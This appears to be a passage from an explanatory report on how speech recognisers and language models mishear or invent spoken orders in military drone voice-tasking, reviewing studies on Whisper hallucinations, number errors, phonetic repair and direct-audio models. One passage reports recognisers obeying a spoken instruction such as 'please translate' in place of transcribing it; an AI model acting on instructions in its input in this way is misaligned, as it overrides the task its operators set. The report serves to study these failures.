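| Case | Most likely origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences added to interview clips (Koenecke and colleagues) | Invented by the recogniser | Researchers compared Whisper's transcripts with what the speakers said |
| Inventions in public meetings and developers' transcripts (Burke and Schellmann) | Invented by the recogniser | Users' own counts, given to journalists |
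| Officer turned into a frog | Real speech, misattributed | Two conflicting police accounts |
| Cat in a child's file | Real speech, wrongly included | One interview |
| False report of suicidal ideation | Probably added by the language model | One interview |
| Tests, referral and "no masses found" in Ontario | Probably added by the language model | Finished notes and the simulated consultations |
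| Wrong drug in Ontario | Misheard by the recogniser or changed by the language model | Finished notes and the simulated consultations |
| "Fishfingers or flies or trees" | Unknown | One interview |

The origin of the error is firmly established only in the first row, where the researchers had the audio, an accurate human transcript and the recogniser's own output. In the cases that also involve a language model, the recogniser's transcript is missing.

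### Military cases

The closest military example comes from intelligence work. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was heavily using AI tools to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic communications. Officers described one error in which a machine translation confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "rocket launcher grip" and "payment". The recogniser may have transcribed that word correctly, so the case belongs with errors introduced after transcription. The Associated Press did not establish which OpenAI model the military used, so the report is not evidence that Whisper invented text there. A faulty transcript or translation can still help put the wrong person on a target list, which may be worse than sending a drone the wrong way. But analysts read this material as information, and no machine carries it out as an order.

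As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a machine acting on a military order that a recogniser had invented. This is weak evidence that it has not happened. Suppose that soldiers have given N spoken orders to machines, that a share p of these led a machine to act on an invented command, and that a share r of those incidents became public. The expected number of public reports is

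N × p × r

Even if the expected number of public reports were 3, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. With 100,000 orders and one incident in a hundred becoming public, the share of orders that lead to an incident (p) could be 0.3%, or 300 incidents that nobody outside the armed forces has heard about. These figures are illustrative, since no army has published the real ones.

N and r are both probably small. Most known use of voice tasking has been in demonstrations, training and trials. Armed forces often keep the details of failures secret, and an operator who sees a drone turn the wrong way may correct it without reporting the error. Even an investigator might not recognise the cause, because an invented order can look just like a real one in the transcript. Without the audio, the investigator would naturally conclude that the operator misspoke.

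The absence of reports would mean more if armies kept the audio, the transcript and the resulting task for every order. In the collision near Washington, investigators could identify the words the Black Hawk's crew missed because they knew both what the controller had said and what had come through in the helicopter. For a voice-controlled drone, they would need the audio from both the operator's microphone and the recogniser's input, since the radio link may have changed it.

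## What a language model does with a faulty transcript

A faulty transcript does not always produce a faulty task. The language model that turns the text into a task can do four things with an error, shown here for the river order ("Drone two, do not cross the river, hold at fifty"):

| Outcome | What the recogniser wrote | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the error | "Drone too, do not cross…" | Gives the task to drone 2 |
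| Passes the error on | "…hold at fifteen" | Sets the height to 15 metres |
| Makes the error worse | "…hold at fifth" | Guesses, and sets the height to 15 metres |
| Flags the error | "…hold at fifth" | Asks the operator for the height |

A person would query "Hold at fifth", but a language model that guesses wrong turns it into a normal-looking order such as "Hold at fifteen". In a real example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), background noise led Whisper to transcribe "Heat down" as "Feet down", and a small language model then produced a command to deactivate the feet. Whisper got only the noun wrong, but the language model also changed the action from decreasing to deactivating. Checking the command against a list of valid objects would have stopped it, but a check like that would miss "fifteen" because it is a valid height.

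### Why fluent errors are hard to spot without the sound

A recogniser may rate "fifteen" as more likely than "fifty" by 20 to 1 or by 51 to 49, but the transcript contains only "fifteen" in either case. A language model that receives only the text has to judge "hold at fifteen" by its plausibility, and both heights are plausible. The model can also accept whole invented sentences if they are plausible.

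Warning a language model that a transcript may contain errors does not tell it what the speaker said. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, synthesised 1,500 spoken questions, added noise and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. In one transcript, the Korean for "Qing dynasty" became "first dynasty". Four language models then answered the transcribed questions using a written passage. Telling the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors changed the scores of the two largest by less than one percentage point and lowered another's by more than three.

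Stronger language models did not make up for bad transcripts either. With noise 5 dB weaker than the speech, all four models kept about 96% of their score with the correct text. With noise 10 dB stronger than the speech, they kept between 63% and 71%, and the two largest models were in the middle of that range. All four are older models, and the best models of late 2026 may make better use of a warning. But if both readings fit the passage or the mission, a better model has no additional information for choosing between them.

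Developers can give the language model several candidate transcripts from the recogniser instead of one. If one has "fifty" and another "fifteen", the model can at least detect that the number is uncertain. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the recogniser's top five candidates for noisy recordings of meetings and dinner parties. Its corrections removed 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% in the dinner parties. Picking the best of the five every time would have removed 28% and 27%, so the model usually missed the better wording even when one of the candidates contained it. Asking speakers to repeat the doubtful words removed up to 23% of the errors in the meetings, although the researchers simulated the replies.

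A recogniser can also attach a confidence score to each word, but a missing word has no score. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors on a recogniser's internal values. On clear speech with unfamiliar terms or accents, these detectors found 58% of the errors, while a method based on confidence scores found 24%. A separate detector for missing words found 92% of the omissions when the researchers cut pieces out of the audio, but only 40% when they simulated lost data packets, which is closer to what happens on a digital radio link. Any system that passes only the text to the language model loses this information.

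### Which errors change the action

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how often a transcription error leads to a wrong command. For each of 594 spoken requests, a language model had to call the right software function with the right values, or recognise that no function was needed. The model was right 82.3% of the time with the correct text, and 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with transcripts from three recognisers whose word error rates were 6% to 8%.

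The researchers then took 210 of the requests and made one small change at a time to the correct text, such as replacing "22" with "32" in a request to set the temperature. In a few cases the change turned a wrong action into a right one.

| Altered part of the request | Right action became wrong | Wrong action became right | Net loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
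| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Words that select the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Anything else | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

In the river order, "not" and "fifty" are therefore the words to worry about. A second language model gave the same ranking for both, with slightly smaller losses. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026), which tested a similar task, also found that misheard names and numbers were the main bottleneck. Military orders are full of names and numbers, such as call signs, grid references, headings and heights.

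Most requests with changed numbers still led to the right action, which is odd because a model that reads "32" should have no way of knowing that the speaker said "22". Perhaps the rest of the request often revealed the original number. A short order such as "hold at fifty" has no such redundancy, so a changed number could lead to the wrong action much more often.

Nearly half of the newly wrong commands contained a wrong value in an otherwise correct call, and under 3% were malformed. Planning software that checks only whether a task is complete and in the right format would therefore accept most of them.

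### The Mälardalen drone-swarm experiment

The closest public test of a complete voice-tasking chain is *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026), from Mälardalen University in Sweden. The researchers connected Whisper to Rnj1, a language model small enough to run on a local computer. A program generated random commands for a swarm, and a speech synthesiser read them in voices cloned from 14 recordings covering 11 accents. Each command went through the chain once as clean audio and once with added noise. The results come from 10,000 iterations.

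For each command, the language model had to give an intent, a target, any parameters such as a location, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It could choose from 13 intents (including survey, zoom, land and abort) and nine targets (five individual drones, three teams and "all drones"). If the intent was unclear, it had to answer "unknown".

The researchers ran the model with and without instructions for phonetic repair, which means replacing a transcribed word with a similar-sounding word that makes sense in the command. For example, a number should follow "drone", so the model changes "drone tree" to "drone three". The instructions required the model to change as few words as possible and to lower its confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it made a repair.

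The design also has a set of rules for deciding what to do with the result:

1. Reject the command if the drone cannot carry it out in its present state, such as an order to land when it is already on the ground.
2. Ask the operator to repeat the command if the confidence is below a lower threshold.
3. Tell the operator if no drone matches the target, and ask which one if several do.
4. Ask for confirmation of a critical command, such as abort, however high the confidence.
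5. Carry out any other command if the confidence reaches an upper threshold, and otherwise ask for confirmation.

The rules depend heavily on the two thresholds, but Ameri and colleagues give no values for them. If the upper threshold were 0.8, a repair that lowered the confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 would not trigger a confirmation. The confidence is the language model's own estimate of how well it interpreted the text. It doesn't reflect how clear the sound was, so a misheard order that reads fluently may well get a high score.

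| Audio | Phonetic repair | Intent right | Target right | Both right | Rate of wrongly executed critical commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% | 0.414 |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% | 0.153 |
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% | 0.320 |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% | 0.074 |

The chain did better on noisy commands with repair than on clean commands without it. One reason is that Whisper often wrote "too" for "two", "read" for "red" and "blew" for "blue", even in clean audio. A fixed list of accepted spellings, like the one in the Navy's training software, could correct these without a language model. The experiment did not compare the language model with such a list, so it probably overstates what the model contributes. Even in the best case, the intent or the target was wrong for three commands in ten.

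The rates in the last column are harder to interpret. Under the rules, a wrong critical command should go ahead only if the operator confirms it, but the experiment had no operator, so the rates probably count commands that the chain would have accepted before any confirmation. It is also unclear what they are shares of. In noise without repair, the rate was 0.414 for critical commands and 0.222 for others. Together these exceed the 57.5% of commands with a wrong intent or target, so the two rates probably have different denominators. The researchers also planted some faults by changing 5% of harmless intents into critical ones ("report" into "abort", for example) and leaving the target out of 15% of commands. The large fall in critical failures with repair is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

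### What the swarm software misheard

"Zoom" was by far the hardest intent. Whisper transcribed it as "soon", "zone" or "seen", and "Drone four, zoom" became "Drone person", which loses both the number and the verb, so a language model could only guess which drone should do what. "Show feed" became "Sophie", which a language model could correct because the two sound alike and no drone is called Sophie. "Waypoint" sometimes became "eight point", which adds a number that nobody said. The chain almost always recognised "altitude", even in noise, because few other words resemble it. An army could therefore choose long, distinctive command words, though this would give up some of the free phrasing that developers promise.

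The language model misinterpreted some commands even though the transcript was correct. "Stop what you are doing" could mean suspend, which makes the drone hover, or abort, which makes it return or land, and the model sometimes picked the wrong one. Defining each intent more clearly might prevent these errors, but a better recogniser would not.

Phonetic repair improved intent recognition for every accent. The gains were roughly 3 to 11 percentage points in clean audio. In noise they were often above 10, and reached 15.8 for Jamaican English. Ameri and colleagues conclude that accents with low accuracy gained more, but the male Indian voice started at 60.5% and gained 6.8 points in noise, while the female one started at 70.7% and gained 11.8. The four largest gains in noise were all for female voices. Each combination of accent and sex had only one voice, so these differences may come from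 the individual recordings or from how well the synthesiser copied them.

The use of synthetic speech is the most serious limitation. Some of it was so poor that people found it hard to understand. The researchers argue that this makes the test more realistic, because real operators also speak unclearly. But a synthesiser's faults may differ from those of a breathless or shouting soldier, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The chain also had no radio link. Every recording contained a command, so the experiment cannot show what phonetic repair does with static, engine noise or a conversation between crew members.

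### Repair can rescue an order or create one

Repairing the transcript is useful because the swarm software would otherwise have misinterpreted or rejected most noisy commands, and an operator under fire may not have time to repeat them. A fixed list of commands also makes repair fairly reliable, because few of them sound alike.

The same closed list creates a danger when nobody has given an order. Repair means finding the valid command that best fits the text, and with 13 intents and nine targets, one will often fit a little. If a crew member calls out to a colleague named Sophie while the key is pressed, the software might switch on a video feed. That would do no harm, but "all aboard" could become "all drones, abort". Invented transcripts could also be turned into commands. The swarm software can return "unknown", which should prevent some of these errors, but nobody has measured how often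 it does so when the text contains no command.

Recognisers have a similar fault. Developers often give them a list of expected words to help them recognise names and technical terms. According to *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), researchers have long known that such a recogniser may insert words from the list that nobody said, which they call over-biasing. If a chain uses the same mission vocabulary in both the recogniser and the repair step, both could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

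Repair can also damage a correct transcript. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V2 to correct transcripts of Chinese speech. With a plain instruction, the model raised the character error rate from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly by adding text. The model dates from 2024, so this figure is mainly of historical interest. With several rounds of checking, the same model lowered the error rate to 4.7%. It fully corrected 383 wrong sentences but spoiled 98 that had been right. Some of the unwanted changes were attempts to improve the speaker's grammar. Radio orders leave out many words on purpose, so a model may make similar changes to them. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve recognisers' output, rates the robustness of correcting text afterwards as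 low to medium, the lowest of the five approaches it compares.

### Repair with evidence from outside the transcript

Repair is more reliable when the model has information that does not come from the damaged sound. The air traffic study *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* tested this with aircraft near Prague airport. If a late key press removes the first three words of "lufthansa one two four lima echo" and "ryanair three five four lima echo", both become "four lima echo", and no language model can tell them apart from the text alone. The aircraft's positions might show which one was meant, because controllers tend to give certain types of command in certain parts of the sky.

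The software first works out the type of command, such as a change of height, and then favours aircraft in places where controllers usually give that command. Adding aircraft positions raised accuracy by up to 15% when the word error rate was above 60%. With no transcript at all, the software still identified the right aircraft in 16% to 37% of cases, depending on how damaged its training transcripts were. A random choice among the roughly 30 aircraft in the area would be right about 3% of the time. The researchers tested the software on only about a hundred artificially damaged transcripts, so these figures are approximate.

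This result shows that positions contain useful evidence, and the study suggests that the method could work in the military domain, where commanders often know where their units are. But software that names an aircraft without receiving a single word will be wrong at least 63% of the time, and its answer looks the same as one based on a clear transcript. It also favours routine orders, so it would probably pick the wrong drone when an order sends one somewhere unexpected. It is therefore safer to use positions to check a transcript than to replace it.

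Language models often answer a garbled question when they should ask what was meant. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, an Indian language, using either the correct text or transcripts with a word error rate of about 30%. The transcripts made 11.9% of the answers worse and 4.8% better, and left the rest unchanged. Given how many words were wrong, the model worked around the errors well. In one case, however, the recogniser turned "What causes ringworm?" into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?". The model answered "heat" instead of "fungus", and did not point out that the question made no sense.

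A language model can also handle transcription errors more easily in a quiz question than in an order. A quiz question has one correct answer, which the model may already have learned, and a few correctly transcribed words can be enough to find it. But the model cannot have learned in advance whether the speaker wants a drone to hold at 15 metres or 50.

The Telugu study also tested adding a translation step, which a coalition whose members speak different languages might need. Gemini's answers averaged 3.63 out of 5 with the correct Telugu text and 3.40 with the better recogniser's transcripts. When software translated those transcripts into English first, the average fell to 2.51 or 2.80, depending on the translator. Much of that drop came from translation itself, since translating the correct text also lowered the scores. A coalition may do better with a language model that takes orders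 in each operator's own language.

### How the errors combine

A simple formula shows how much each part of the chain matters:

Wrong action = e(1 − r)(1 − d) + (1 − e)m(1 − f)

- e is the share of transcripts with an error that matters.
- r is the share of those errors that the language model repairs.
- d is the share of unrepaired errors that the system or the operator detects before anything happens.
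- m is the share of correct transcripts that the language model misreads, as when it confuses suspend with abort.
- f is the share of those misreadings that somebody or something detects.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If e is 0.2, r is 0.5, d is 0.6, m is 0.02 and f is 0.3, then

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.040 + 0.011 ≈ 5.1%

About 5% of orders would lead to a wrong action. Without repair (r = 0), 9.1% would, so repair seems to prevent nearly half of the wrong actions.

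That comparison assumes that repair does not affect detection, which is doubtful. A failed repair often leaves a valid but wrong command, which is harder to notice than nonsense. If repair lowered d from 0.6 to 0.2, the share of wrong actions would go back up to 9.1% and the benefit would disappear. Whether repair makes a system safer therefore depends on both how many errors it fixes and how well the system detects the ones that remain. The swarm experiment's rule of lowering the confidence after each repair is an attempt to protect d.

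The formula also leaves out correct transcripts that the language model spoils. In the example, the model fixes 10% of all transcripts. If it spoiled one for every four it fixed, as in the study by Fang and colleagues, it would spoil 2.5% of all transcripts. If these errors had the same 30% chance of detection as other misreadings, the share of wrong actions would rise from 5.1% to about 6.9%.

Other omissions are harder to quantify. The formula applies only when somebody has given an order, so it does not cover transcripts invented from engine noise or static. It treats every wrong action as equally serious, although a needless zoom and a needless landing are very different. It also leaves out false alarms, when the system questions an order it understood correctly. It uses one set of averages, whereas heavy noise probably raises e and lowers r and d at the same time. An army would need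 to measure these values for itself.

### Simulated errors in artillery requests

*Natural Language Processing for Joint Fire Observer Training* (Roque, Georgila and colleagues, 2010) describes software for the US Army that offers a way to make such measurements. The software helped instructors at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, train soldiers to request artillery fire by radio. A speech recogniser transcribed the trainee's request, and the software extracted details such as the grid reference. It fired the simulated mission as soon as it had enough information. A grid reference with a wrong digit would still complete the request, although a human instructor could take over.

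The team wanted to extend the software to air support, where soldiers speak more freely. One speaker described a landmark that "almost looks like a martini glass at the south end of that lake". The fastest recognisers had word error rates of 10% to 14% on artillery requests alone, and 42% to 47% on a later collection that also included air support. The recognisers are long out of date, and the collections differ in more than phrasing, but the gap in error rates is still a warning for developers who want to replace fixed commands with ordinary language.

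Because recordings were scarce, Roque and colleagues built a program that adds realistic errors to correct text. It learned from pairs of lines containing the speaker's words and the recogniser's version. One setting adjusted the word error rate between about 4% and 45%. In one example, "direction two zero four five" became "direction six two zero four five".

Artillery directions usually use mils, of which there are 6,400 in a circle, so a direction of 62045 is impossible and simple software could reject it. A language model that tried to repair it might drop the last digit, giving 6204, a valid direction about 126 degrees from the right one. If the recogniser had changed a digit instead of adding one, and written 2945, even a strict format check would have accepted it.

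The simulated errors closely matched the real recogniser's average rate but varied less from one message to the next (a standard deviation of 21 to 22 percentage points, compared with 29 for the recogniser). A test based on them would therefore include too few of the worst transcripts, where a language model has to guess most. The team planned to use the program to find the error rates at which the training system would stop working, but left that to future research. Developers could run the same test on a voice-tasking system without flying a drone, by damaging the text of known orders and counting how many of the resulting tasks are repaired, wrong or flagged.

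## Whether giving the model the audio directly avoids the problem

A direct-audio model takes in the sound of an order, so it does not have to rely on a single transcript. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the usual design. The encoder, often taken from Whisper, passes its vectors to a connector network, which converts them into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model also receives a written instruction. A system instructed to produce a transcript is a recogniser built on a language model. If the instruction is to produce a finished task instead, the system may never write out the operator's words.

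Suppose a drone is at 30 metres and the operator says "climb to fifty" through static. The sound fits "fifteen" slightly better, by 1.2 to 1. A recogniser without access to the drone's height writes "climb to fifteen". The language model behind it then receives an order that makes no sense, with no sign that "fifty" was nearly as good a match. A direct-audio model could weigh the sound against the drone's height. If "fifteen" is a twentieth as likely as "fifty" in this situation, the earlier formula gives

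odds of "fifteen" against "fifty" = F × L = 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06

or about 17 to 1 in favour of the right height. With "hold at fifty", the drone's height offers less of a clue, and the model could at best notice that the number is unclear and ask. Neither design can recover the sound of a word that the radio cut off.

### Korean questions in noise

Jung and Choi compared the two designs on 1,500 spoken Korean questions. The cascade combined Whisper large-v3 with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The direct-audio model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is built around a version of the same language model. Both answered the questions first with clean audio and then at seven noise levels from +20 to −10 dB. The scores below are out of 100 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

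| Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong characters in Whisper's transcripts | Cascade | Direct-audio model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3% | 81.3 | 85.0 | 3.7 |
| +10 dB | 5% | 80.6 | 85.0 | 4.4 |
| +5 dB | 7% | 79.5 | 84.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 dB | 11% | 76.1 | 81.4 | 5.3 |
| −5 dB | 26% | 66.6 | 73.5 | 6.9 |
| −10 dB | 50% | 51.8 | 63.0 | 11.2 |

Part of the difference does not come from transcription. Given the correct text, the cascade's language model scored 81.9, still below the direct-audio model's score on clean audio, so the direct-audio model was evidently better at answering the questions. It is fairer to compare how much each design lost between clean audio and −10 dB, which was 29.5 points for the cascade and 22.0 for the direct-audio model. Most of that advantage appeared only when the noise was louder than the speech.

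Jung and Choi also looked at 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. In 88% of them the error was in a word that carries meaning, and in the other 12% in a grammatical particle. The cascade scored 64 on the first group and 68 on the second. A single Korean character is a whole syllable and often a whole unit of meaning, so these errors are closer to a wrong word in English than to a spelling mistake. The direct-audio model answered correctly in the examples the researchers show, but they do not give its score on all 1,206.

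One synthetic voice read all the questions. The researchers also removed every question containing digits, so the study provides little evidence about headings, heights and grid references.

### Spoken commands

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* is closer to voice tasking because the models had to turn requests to a home assistant into structured commands. It used Whisper and the same family of language models in two sizes, and added the voices of three to seven other people as background noise. The table gives scores out of 100, with the direct-audio model first and the cascade second.

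| What the model had to get right | Clean | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole command, simple requests (larger models) | 99.3 / 98.3 | 87.8 / 82.9 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| Whole function call (larger models) | 90.2 / 89.7 | 76.8 / 73.6 | 55.3 / 44.8 |
| Intent, varied requests (larger models) | 86.0 / 82.0 | 59.5 / 50.7 | 33.3 / 26.1 |
| Exact values, varied requests (larger models) | 65.1 / 59.8 | 42.3 / 39.6 | 22.4 / 20.7 |
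| Exact values, varied requests (smaller models) | 61.4 / 59.6 | 38.8 / 39.0 | 20.2 / 20.4 |

The direct-audio models were clearly better at recognising what kind of action the speaker wanted. At 5 dB, the smaller one correctly lowered the heat in the "Heat down" example, which Whisper had transcribed as "Feet down". Whisper also transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately", and the cascade switched off a privacy mode, while the direct-audio model set the brightness to zero.

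Results for exact values, such as dates and names, were less encouraging. The larger direct-audio model's advantage shrank from 5.3 points in clean audio to 1.7 at 0 dB, and the smaller one had no advantage in heavy noise. In one example, when a speaker asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly and the cascade chose rap, but the direct-audio model chose rock.

Both designs also failed often. Even the larger direct-audio model got nearly a quarter of the function calls wrong at 5 dB, a noise level close to that of the spiral dive in the 2004 cockpit tests. But it was faster than the cascade, taking 0.88 seconds per request on a data-centre processor compared with 1.11.

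### Why exact values may be the weak point

Several words in a request usually indicate the same kind of action. In "I would like to hear some rap music", both "hear" and "music" suggest playing something, so the model can miss one of them and still get the intent right. But only "rap" gives the genre, just as only "fifty" gives the height in "hold at fifty".

That explains why values are harder than intents, but not why a direct-audio model would lose its advantage on them. One possible reason is that a correct transcript contains the value as text, which the language model only has to copy. A direct-audio model has to pick the word from the sound while also working out the task, and "rock" is a common genre that sounds similar to "rap". Training may also contribute, because the researchers adapted both designs using only written commands, so the direct-audio model was never trained to copy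 values from sound. Training on spoken orders might therefore reduce the problem, though an army would have to record them.

For orders, this weakness matters more than the gain in recognizing intent, because a wrong height in an otherwise normal task is harder to notice than a wrong action. Neither study reports a separate score for numbers, so it is unknown whether a direct-audio model would confuse "fifty" and "fifteen" more or less often than a cascade.

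### A test that favoured the cascade

The two studies share two authors and tested the same family of direct-audio models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested four other direct-audio models and found the opposite result in noise. The tasks used synthetic voices and included judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and answering common-sense questions. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, a cascade with Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points, while the direct-audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on those two tasks. On positive and negative sentences, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind.

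All three studies used the same version of Whisper, so their results probably disagree because the direct-audio models and the tasks differed. The cascade in the command study lost 38 points on simple requests at the same noise level, which shows how much harder those recordings were for Whisper. Newer direct-audio models may do better than any of these. We can't tell which system is more robust from the design alone.

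Billa also examined two of the direct-audio models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and found that both form something like a transcript internally. Removing the information that predicted the text brought accuracy close to zero on every task. Removing an equally large random part lowered Ultravox's score for sorting news stories by topic by only 4 points. Both models also retained information about pitch and loudness, but removing it lowered Ultravox's score for recognising emotions by just 3 points.

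A direct-audio model can therefore receive an operator's tone or hesitation without making much use of it. The three openly available models recognised emotions correctly in 30% to 44% of cases, compared with 52% for the cascade, which had only the words. Billa suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words and different tones. These tests did not address whether the models keep more than one possible hearing of a word, such as "fifty" and "fifteen".

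### Invented text in recognisers built on language models

Replacing Whisper's decoder with a large language model does not stop a recogniser from writing text when nobody is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (the title refers to whispered speech, not OpenAI's model), Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such recognisers on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with speech too faint to transcribe. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, Fun-ASR for 29.3%, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The researchers give no figure for Whisper on these clips, and Whisper's published rates elsewhere vary too widely for a comparison.

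The researchers' own system wrote text for only 4.5%. It estimates how unreliable the sound is and passes that estimate to the language model. But its training also included many hours of pure noise, which could explain much of the improvement. The researchers mainly credit the part that gives the language model an overall estimate of sound quality, yet they measured that part's separate contribution only on whispered speech.

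As with Whisper, invented text is rare in tests on ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports it in 0.014% of English samples for each of four recognisers, including a version of Qwen3-ASR. The highest rate was about 0.4%, for speech that switches between languages.

Language models also introduce other faults into speech recognition. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, collected cases in which recognisers translated speech instead of transcribing it, repeated phrases or dropped most of what the speaker said. Some acted on a spoken instruction, such as "please translate", instead of writing it down. The researchers chose recordings that had made each recogniser fail, so their collection does not show how common these faults are. But soldiers give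 each other instructions all the time, and a recogniser should write down "translate that for the Polish crew" without translating anything.

Kuang and colleagues reduced these faults by making the recogniser choose, among words it scored as almost equally likely, the one that best fitted the sound. The method removed 39% to 57% of the failures, depending on the recogniser. Of the 3,997 outputs they then checked, 29% were close to what the speaker had said, and 52% contained ordinary recognition errors. In a military order, the method could therefore replace an obvious loop with a single wrong number.

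These rates are for systems that write transcripts. None of the three comparisons between direct-audio models and cascades included a recording without speech, so they don't show how often a direct-audio model would turn engine noise into a task. Such an error might be worse than an invented transcript, because any mistake may be harmful when a model fills in a form with fixed fields.

### Losing the transcript

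In a cascade, the operator can read the transcript before the vehicle moves. If the river order appears as "Drone two, do cross the river", the operator can see that "not" is missing. A direct-audio model that produces only a task might leave the field for forbidden actions empty, and an operator in a hurry could overlook an empty field more easily than a wrong sentence.

Developers could ask the direct-audio model for a transcript as well as a task, but the two might not agree. The model could write "fifty" in the transcript and still set the height to 15 metres. A correct transcript would then reassure the operator about a wrong task. The model's internal text is also an unreliable check. When Billa extracted it from Ultravox, about a third of the extracted tokens appeared in the correct transcript, and "House of Commons on April 27th 1992" came out as "the House of Commons in July". The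 extraction method is crude, so the model may have had the right date in a form that the method could not extract.

A separate recogniser running alongside the direct-audio model would provide a more independent record, and the system could ask for confirmation of any order on which the two disagree. The vehicle or soldier would have to carry more computing power. Both can also make the same mistake. Ultravox and a cascade with the same language model both got a question about a "mountie" wrong after mishearing the word as "Amante".

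Giving the model the audio directly would also make an investigator's job harder. In a cascade, the transcript shows whether "fifteen" came from the recogniser or the language model, but with a direct-audio model the investigator has only the audio and the task. Playing the model a clean recording of the same words could help, because a correct task would suggest that the damaged sound caused the error. That is possible only if the army has kept the audio and the exact version of the model.

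### Which design military systems use

No public source describes a military voice-tasking system that gives the audio directly to a large language model, though most give too little detail to rule one out. Anura did not work this way in March 2025, because it had no large language model, but Primordial Labs did not explain whether the software produced a transcript. The announcement of the company's work with General Dynamics, as Singsit reports it, mentions only natural-language control.

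Bloomberg describes OpenAI's role as translating commands, which fits both designs. DIU does not prescribe how software in the Pentagon contest should process speech. A cascade would suit the contest's mix of voice and text input, since typed and transcribed orders could go through the same language model. Breaking Defense reports that the software may have to run without a cloud connection, which would limit the size of the models in either design.

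The Russian system probably uses a transcript, since Миронов describes the same steps for spoken and typed commands. The Army Research Laboratory's JUDI, an American prototype from 2020, used a statistical classifier to work out a soldier's intent, according to Biometric Update's *Military takes robot interaction to the next damn level*. It is mainly of historical interest. The Mälardalen swarm software is a cascade, but it is a university project.

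Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in DIU's announcement that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why". A display of the finished task can show an operator what a drone is about to do, but it is harder to explain why it chose 15 metres without a transcript of the order as the software interpreted it.

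## Keeping a recogniser silent without losing real speech

To stop a recogniser from writing text when nobody is speaking, developers can filter out noise before it reaches the recogniser, discard output with suspicious scores, delete phrases that recognisers often invent, adjust the model's internal values while it runs, or retrain it. Any of these methods can also delete real speech. If a filter mistakes a faint "abort" for static, the drone keeps flying. Developers therefore need to measure both how often text still appears over non-speech audio and how much real speech is lost. Most researchers measured lost speech on audiobooks, which are far clearer than a voice on a military radio.

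### Voice activity detectors

A voice activity detector scores how likely each short slice of sound is to contain speech, and the software cuts slices that score below a threshold. The simplest detectors measure only loudness. Neural detectors such as Silero and TEN learn from recordings to distinguish speech from other sounds.

A good speech detector can prevent most inventions. When Barański and colleagues added other sounds to recordings of speech, 21.3% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. Running the Silero detector before Whisper cut that share to 0.2% and the word error rate from 105% to 8%. With WebRTC, an older detector, the share was 12.5% and the word error rate was 68%. A noise filter did not reduce the inventions.

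Detectors do worse on some other sounds. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds, so about two in five of these noise clips could still reach the recogniser.

Other people's voices are a harder problem. *Window Size Matters* (Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about seven hours of audiobook speech mixed with nine kinds of noise. The main measure is the probability that a detector scores a random slice of speech higher than a random slice without speech, so guessing gives 0.5. TEN reached 0.917 overall and a loudness detector about 0.76. When the noise was a babble of voices, TEN fell to 0.657 with the speaker 5 dB louder than the babble, and to 0.509 with the speaker 5 dB quieter. Babble is speech too, so in a crowded vehicle the detector would pass the rest of the crew's conversation to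 the recogniser.

A detector's performance also depends on how developers feed it audio. Silero scored 0.920 on 30-millisecond slices but 0.627 on 20-millisecond ones, probably because Kumar and colleagues had to pad the shorter slices with digital silence. Many digital radios deliver speech in 20-millisecond frames, so a military developer could easily run into the same problem.

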